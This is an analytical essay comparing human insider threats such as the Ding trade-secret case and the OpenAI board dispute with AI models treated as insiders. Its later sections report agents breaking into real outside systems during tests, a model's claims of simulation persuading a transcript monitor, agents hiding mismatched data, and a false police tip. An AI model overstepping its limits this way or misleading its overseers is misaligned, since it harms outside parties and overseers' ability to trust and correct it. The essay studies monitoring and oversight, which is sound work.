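Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer in June 2022, and by May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing and used a slide to boast of his experience with Google's computing platform.

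Google's monitoring did catch Ding once, when he uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. Some of them contained information about employees, so the company worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. Six days later an investigator questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed an affidavit saying he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

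That same day an intern had scanned Ding's badge at his office in California. He had asked her to do it while he was travelling, and she testified that she did not know he was raising money for a start-up. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come in. A common breach of the rules helped hide a serious one, as with the radiation detector that Russian staff switched off on Thursdays. Google's system should still have flagged that his badge was in California while his laptop was in China, but it did not.

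Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later, somebody outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour, then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. That history already existed on 8 December, and the investigator would have learned far more by reading it then than by asking Ding whether he was honest. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

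At his trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes he kept to help his career. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the alleged secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, but the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction of its kind involving AI.

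In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him, but Miller (2026) reports $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000 in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

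Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If so, it is worrying that Google took 19 months to discover it. The engineer had advertised his experience on a stage in Beijing, which a more careful thief would not have done.

Ding's Chinese nationality would have been a poor reason to suspect him earlier, and Google had better evidence in its own logs. Silicon Valley employs many Chinese engineers, and singling them out would have repeated Angleton's mistake with Slavic surnames. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, had already produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

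### A changed prompt and a contractor's access

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users of the social network X noticed the replies before xAI explained them. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation.

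The change to Grok's prompt was crude, and anyone could see its effects. Someone who altered training data to tilt a model's answers slightly would be much harder to catch. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks so that employees could not change them without review. It did not publicly identify the person responsible, so outsiders cannot tell how senior they were.

Contractors can be insiders too. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, this happened the day Anthropic launched its limited release. Reaching the model is less serious than copying its weights, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that access to a powerful internal model can itself let a dishonest insider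 do much more damage.

### The OpenAI board and its chief executive

Google's investigators could read Ding's upload history without his help. A board of directors is in a weaker position because it gets most of its information about the company from the chief executive it is supposed to oversee.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many admired Altman, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. He was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

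One of the three, Helen Toner, gave her reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to push her out after she published a paper he disliked.

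Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. OpenAI said he had held the fund only as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it. Staff also regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview of technology that was already available, so it was less of an event inside the company than it later became. In 2025 Altman called the affair a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

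After Altman returned to OpenAI, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

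The summary does not establish whether the directors lost trust in Altman because he misled them or because they misunderstood him, and OpenAI has not published the full report. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he was dishonest would have been awkward for them. They also had their own reputations to protect, and no public evidence shows that they influenced the findings.

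Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, sued the company, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, under oath. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter calling for his return. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

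The testimony makes it hard to argue that the directors invented the complaint about candour after the fact, but it is weaker evidence that the complaint was true. Sutskever said much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He also thought the board had rushed the process. The haste is understandable if the directors expected Altman to rally support against them, but it left them with no investigation to cite when staff and investors demanded an explanation.

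### Why management's programme rarely covers management

An insider-risk office normally reports to an executive, who sets its budget and can tell it what to look into. Its staff can open an engineer's files if they suspect him, but to investigate the chief executive they may need permission from someone he appointed, and a false alarm could end their careers. Senior people can also often exempt themselves from security rules, so an act that would look like a violation if an engineer did it looks authorized when they do it.

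The tools are also a poor fit, because software that searches for unusual uploads will not find a misleading answer at a board meeting. To detect that, directors need to check what the chief executive tells them against records or other employees' accounts, and they need a way to hear from those employees without going through him. Sutskever's disappearing email suggests that even one of OpenAI's most senior people, who sat on the board, did not think he had a safe way to raise concerns with the other directors.

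### Leaks and dissent at OpenAI

A company that monitors its staff for leaks will sometimes find employees who shared information because they were worried about safety. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026, and the two sides disagree about whether this was such a case.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

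Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident that July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

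Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share information he was supposed to withhold, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts without knowing exactly what the researchers shared, whether the rules clearly forbade it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who were not raising safety concerns.

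In its public statement, OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information, which is different from deceiving anyone. Ding hid his other jobs and signed a false affidavit. Neither side's public account describes comparable lies by the three researchers.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made other employees less willing to speak. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the firings had already had this effect. People who don't know what they are allowed to say tend to say less than they could, much as Jack Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet because they expected security officials to overreact. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining what the violation was, but that might reveal some of the information it was trying to protect. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators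 with working access to the company.

### What the law protects

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) compared leading AI developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. The law has since begun to require more of developers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers and whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's own requirements, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single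 incident. If an employee shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This directly addresses the problem of management overseeing itself, although the company still runs the channel.

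Other laws fill some of the gaps. California has long protected employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors. EU whistleblower protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US trade secrets statute under which a jury convicted Ding also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

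None of these American protections clearly covers a conversation with METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of the company. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. An OpenAI researcher who reported a concern to any of these would have a much stronger legal claim than one who took the same concern to an evaluator hired by the company, even if the evaluator was better able to understand it.

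## AI companies judging their own models

AI models now produce far more code and text than a company's staff could read, so companies use models to monitor it. The monitor is often a copy of the model it checks, or a close relative from the same company. This is similar to letting employees approve their own expenses, which few firms would do. Researchers have spent several years measuring how well models judge their own work.

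### Models that favour their own work

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above comparable outputs from others. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng showed that models such as GPT-4 could often pick out their own summaries of news articles and tended to score them higher. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, the preference grew. Koki Wataoka and colleagues suggested a simpler cause the same year. Models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own, so a model may favour its own work without recognizing it.

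In 2025 Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some models favoured other models from the same family as well as themselves. A company that replaces self-review with review by a related model may therefore keep part of the bias. The same year, Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji reported that chatbots linked positive words with their own names, their makers and their makers' chief executives more readily than with those of competitors. When the researchers told a model that it was a rival's model, its preference shifted to that rival.

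Self-preference can be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this with questions that have verifiable answers and found that self-preference was most harmful when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when a company most needs a good judge.

### The same action, judged twice

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for this bias, which they defined as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They had the models judge the same action in different settings, which avoided the problem of comparing different answers.

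For the baseline, the researchers put the action in the user's message in a new conversation, as if a user had submitted it for review. In the other two versions, the action appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in its next reply, after the user asked for a rating.

In one experiment, a model wrote fixes for real software problems and rated the correctness of each one. The researchers ran the projects' tests to see which fixes worked. They then measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

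The score was 0.99 when the model rated its code in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the reply after writing it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Its ratings of broken code rose, while its ratings of working code changed less.

A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 could greatly increase the share of bad code that a monitor misses. Suppose the ratings of good and bad code follow bell curves of the same width, and a company sets the cutoff so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5 percent of good code. The monitor would then let through about 5 percent of bad code with a score of 0.99, and about 46 percent with a score of 0.89. Real ratings may not follow such curves, but the example shows how a monitor that still ranks most pairs correctly can miss almost half of the bad code.

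In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in software projects that encouraged insecure code and appeared to come from the projects' maintainers. They kept only the cases in which a model had followed the bad advice, then asked that model whether to approve the resulting code. In one setting, the bias made approval five times as likely.

In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

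Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. Average ratings were usually within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Giving one model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

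The model's behavior clearly resembles the escalation of commitment that Barry Staw found in business students, and Khullar and colleagues cite his experiment. They suggest that training models to behave coherently may make them stand by their earlier actions, but they did not establish the cause. They did show that the model was usually able to judge its own work, because it could do so in a new conversation.

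### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers commonly test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples, which is easy to reuse and lets them compare monitors. But other models or people will have written most of these examples, so the monitor is not judging its own work. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge code that was presented as its own but that it had not written, the score stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on that test would expect a nearly perfect monitor but get the one that scored 0.89 or 0.92. The developer would also have used ratings that did not apply to choose the cutoff for approving code.

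The polygraph studies had a similar weakness, because mock crimes are a poor stand-in for the screening of employees.

The experiments used short, simple tasks compared with the work that AI agents now do, and not every model showed the bias in every setting. In some settings, the bias appeared even when the examples came from elsewhere. Only the software tests showed objectively which ratings were right, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

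A company can avoid the bias fairly easily by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for a rating there. But asking a follow-up question in the old conversation is simpler and cheaper, so developers have a reason to keep doing it unless they know how much accuracy they lose.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems.

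The earliest dated from April, so the company had missed it for about three months. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody came across them by chance. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had largely left out evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

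Sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If reviewers had read a random 1 percent of the runs, they would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reading 10 percent would have raised that chance to slightly less than half. Searching all the runs took about a day once somebody had a reason to do it. The FBI could likewise have checked Robert Hanssen's computer searches years before it arrested him.

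The company's neglect of these tests is understandable, because a test with a fictional target seems unlikely to hurt anyone as long as the network is sealed. Anthropic later said that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration to keep the network sealed, when it needed several layers of defence.

The July search also missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January.

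Anthropic reported the fourth incident on 9 September, after a much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but four known cases are a small sample for estimating how many the search would miss, and the reviewer was the company's own model.

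The UK AI Security Institute, a government body outside Anthropic, reported further problems on 4 August: Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, had taken unauthorized actions in the institute's cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so this rate can't be compared with the one in Anthropic's own records.

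### Taking the model's word for it

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main problem was the open connection, not how the models had learned to behave. The models had often written in their visible reasoning that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as an account of what they believed.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. Along with the open connection, it now blamed the models' willingness to risk harm to finish a task and what it called biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

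The most worrying evidence concerned Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received from the systems it was using, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so at only 1 percent of its steps, and at 72 percent it had described what it saw as part of the simulation.

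The gap between 79 and 1 percent exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the model in the incident was working on a task and nobody had asked it. It did not address the question in 27 percent of the steps. But not being asked does not easily explain the 72 percent of steps where it did address the question and usually got it wrong.

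The researchers also went back to various points in the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At points shortly after it committed to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that they might. Later in the run, the figure fell close to zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

The researchers then gave the model stronger evidence that it was dealing with real systems, at the point where it was about to commit itself. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22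 percent of runs.

Reminding the model of the limits of its task worked for a short time. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but stopped in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity made it more inclined to keep going, which would fit the finding by Khullar and colleagues that models judge an action more leniently after they have taken it.

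In July, the company also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better, because an unreleased research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

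Anthropic had some good reasons for its first explanation. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, the instructions had misinformed the models, and the incidents could not have happened without the open connection. The explanation was also convenient, because an open connection is easier to fix than a model that discounts evidence, and less damaging to a company that sells the model. The CIA also looked for other explanations before it looked for a mole, but it took years to correct itself, while Anthropic did so publicly in six weeks.

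Reading what models write about their own reasoning is likely to become less useful. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what models are doing.

### The excuse that convinced the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its two existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was a classifier that checks each action in the company's coding product before allowing it. The other was a version of Claude that reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

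| Model in the incident | Actions the classifier would have blocked | What the transcript monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

The transcript monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The monitor classified the activity as permitted because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

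This monitor was already working outside the original conversation, as Khullar and colleagues recommend, which keeps it from treating the other model's actions as its own. But it can still accept that model's excuses if it reads them along with the evidence. The FBI officer who looked into Major Hasan had the same problem when he relied on praise that superiors had written to get rid of Hasan.

Removing the reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. The monitor caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

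The classifier's results look better, but it has a similar drawback. Anthropic does not use it in cybersecurity tests because it flags too much. Those tests ask a model to break into computer systems, so a monitor that flags break-ins will flag nearly everything. The company has since built monitors that look specifically for models probing or leaving the test environment, and says they reliably catch these incidents. The designers already knew about the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new one would be.

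People can also ignore correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Some of the tasks rewarded cheating, and the dismissals kept them in use longer. The company had flagged more than 10 percent of its training tasks for some kind of problem during a month-long freeze on changes to them in the spring of 2026. Reviewers with that many warnings to check may get tired of them, as the guards at Y-12 did.

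### The cases reported in the autumn

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had found during training or evaluation. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that among them, one model told itself to invent missing data, and an agent left itself a reminder to hide information that did not match. Another agent had worked out an answer with code but needed an online source to cite, so it put a file on the public internet without asking the user.

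OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that the company did not believe the industry had solved monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer.

Anthropic published more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described models that had, among other things, got around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company said the effects were minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

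On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip form claiming to remember someone who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

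Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them the following week. They then found that it had gone to spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

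The delay is striking because the company was looking for problems during most of those ten weeks. Its searches in July and August concentrated on break-ins during cybersecurity tests, whereas this incident involved a small model filling in a form during a different kind of exercise. Even the search of 481 million transcripts was for incidents of similar or greater severity, so it could have missed the tip while working as intended.

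### Was any of this deception?

The break-ins were mostly not deception. The models did what they were not supposed to do, but Anthropic found no attempt to hide it, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The transcripts recorded every step, which suggests recklessness more than concealment.

The evidence of deception is strongest for Mythos 5's statements about the simulation. When researchers questioned it, it sometimes gave contradictory answers, so at least one of them cannot have honestly reported what it believed. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when they described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed.

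None of this evidence is conclusive. The researchers found that small changes in wording altered the model's answers. Offering the model a private note may suggest to it that there is something to confess. Tools for reading a model's internal activity can produce convincing but false explanations. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

Mythos 5's mistakes nearly always favoured continuing. This is evidence against simple carelessness, but it does not distinguish lying from motivated error, because a model that had formed a convenient belief would make the same mistakes. The difference may not matter much to a monitor. Robert Trivers thought people who believe their own story are better at persuading others, and Mythos 5's story persuaded the transcript monitor whether or not the model had anything that amounted to belief.

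Two of OpenAI's cases come closer to deception. In one, a reminder to hide mismatched information made concealment the explicit aim. In the other, a file created so that an answer would have a source to cite gives the reader a false idea of where the answer came from. Both happened during training or evaluation, and the published descriptions are too short to show whether anybody was misled. The false police tip would also have misled any officer who believed it, but the model was told to carry out an example task on the page and may just have produced the kind of text such a form usually contains.

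Models can behave much more like dishonest employees in scenarios that researchers design for the purpose. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The case studies show that models can act this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

### How models resemble human insiders

Companies already treat their models as possible insider threats. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic considered the risk that a model with access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model that altered those results would be falsifying the evidence its supervisors use to judge it, like a branch office that sends false figures to headquarters.

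The company also depends on the model's work. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it produced two versions, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

Anthropic now considers leaving out the boundary tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. The difference between the two versions was within the range the company had seen between other training runs, and there was some weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. The evidence about safety was slight and uncertain, while the benefit in usability was obvious to everyone who tried the model. The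 managers at Barings faced a more extreme version of this imbalance, with only a warning from the auditors to weigh against large profits.

Human and AI insiders can also both explain their own behavior. A Google investigator asked Linwei Ding whether he had another job and closed the case when he said no. Anthropic at first accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation as the explanation for its behavior. Even after criticizing itself for this, the company said that in practice it still trusted a model's visible reasoning and answers to questions more than evidence from its other methods, because researchers had the most experience interpreting that reasoning and those answers.

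### Where the comparison fails

Researchers can come close to putting a model back in an earlier situation, changing one fact and seeing whether it acts the same way. Investigators could never do this with Aldrich Ames to see whether he would still have walked to the Soviet embassy in April 1985. Researchers reran the research model and learned that its good behaviour had probably been lucky. They also showed the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and learned that the model could recognize a real system. Interviewing a human suspect could not have established either point as directly.

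A company can also read everything a model wrote during a task, which would be intolerable surveillance of a person. Pausing a model for an hour because of a false alarm does it much less harm than a false accusation does to an employee, whose career could be ruined. If the evidence required depends on the harm each kind of error does, the company should be willing to act on much weaker evidence against a model than against an employee. The remaining harm is mostly interrupted work and lost reviewer time, although that can be large if a monitor flags half of what a model does.

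Reruns have a weakness specific to models, which may recognize a test and behave better or worse in it than they do at work. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident in 150 simulated runs, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of them. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true, so the result does not show what they would do to a real target.

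AI companies also lack the usual warning signs, such as unexplained wealth or quarrels with a supervisor, and a model has no past employer who can vouch for its conduct. They do have records of the model's behaviour in other conversations, which are much larger than any personnel file but may not cover the situation that matters.

The most important difference is that copies of a model share its faults. If one officer in a spy service is a traitor, most of his colleagues are loyal, and one of them may report him. If training has given a model a bad habit, every copy has it, including those a company uses as monitors. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 may have learned to assume it was in a simulation because so much of its training took place in simulations. Other models trained in similar environments may make the same assumption.

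Suppose a monitor misses 20 percent of harmful actions. Three such monitors with unrelated errors would all miss the same action only 0.8 percent of the time. But if the three were copies of one model and shared a blind spot covering 15 percent of harmful actions, together they would still miss about 15 percent, even if their other errors were unrelated, and adding more copies would not help.

Fresh copies of a model can help monitor the original for faults that develop during a run, but not for faults that were present before the run began. In the Mythos 5 incident, fresh copies judged the evidence much better than the original had, because the fault came largely from what the original had already done in its long run. A model from another company would be less likely to share a fault that was present from the start, though it might still share some, since developers train their models on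 much of the same text and with similar methods.

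## What brings internal deception to light

Having a competitor's model check a company's own model is too new a remedy to have much of a record. Remedies against human insiders are older, and fraud examiners record which ones lead to discoveries. Psychologists and economists have also tested a few in experiments.

### How organizations find fraud

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate theft, bribery and false accounting by employees. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of them. Internal audits found 15 percent, and managers reviewing their staff's work found 13 percent. About one in 20 came to light by accident, and external auditors found no more than 3 percent. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months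 when it was discovered.

More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. They often know things an auditor would not think to ask about. A colleague knew that Aldrich Ames's wife was not rich, and somebody outside Google knew that Linwei Ding had been pitching a start-up in Beijing.

Organizations with a formal way to report fraud found it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Part of that gap may exist because well-run organizations are more likely to set up a hotline. Many people don't use one, and those who reported informally went most often to their direct supervisor, who may have the most to lose from the news. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

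All of these frauds were detected, and ACFE acknowledges that they do not represent all fraud. Tips therefore expose less than 43 percent of all frauds. The share is about 21 percent if half of frauds stay hidden, and about 4 percent if nine in ten do. Like the 97 percent figure for computer saboteurs, the finding that 84 percent of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign does not account for honest employees who show the same signs.

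Surveillance and monitoring may seem to find fraud faster than they really do. Frauds that these methods uncovered had lasted a median of six months, while those that the victim learned of from the police had lasted 24. ACFE suggests that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster. But surveillance might catch simple frauds early and miss the difficult ones, which then continue until the police come across them. Its median would then be short no matter how many frauds it missed.

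A spy service should also expect fewer useful tips than a business does. A supplier who loses a contract to a bribe has a reason to complain and somebody to complain to. Most of the people betrayed by Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, couldn't complain because they were in Soviet prisons or dead.

### Bank records, random audits and enforced leave

After his arrest, Robert Hanssen told investigators that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. The FBI had never required him to disclose his finances in detail, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). His bank accounts would have shown large amounts of cash that he could not explain.

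A disclosure form exposes a dishonest employee only if somebody compares it with bank records, because the employee can lie on it. Charles McGonigal, who ran counterintelligence at the FBI's New York office until 2018, took $225,000 in cash from a former Albanian intelligence officer and left it off his forms. The forms did not expose him at the time, but they made him easier to prosecute, and in 2023 he pleaded guilty to concealing the payments.

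Audits have better evidence behind them. In 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken published an experiment on more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. He told some villages that government auditors would definitely examine their project, while the rest faced the usual chance of about 4 percent. Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The share of spending that had gone missing was about eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit, against a baseline of about 28 percent.

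Few institutions can audit everyone, but they can choose people at random. An insider then cannot predict when he will be audited, and being chosen does not imply suspicion. Suppose a security office examines the finances and computer use of 5 percent of its staff each year, and an audit exposes 80 percent of the spies it covers. The office has a 4 percent chance of catching a particular spy in any year. If the years are independent, it has about a 31 percent chance of catching him within nine years, roughly how long Ames spied before he was caught. Auditing 20 percent of the staff each year would raise that to about 79 percent.

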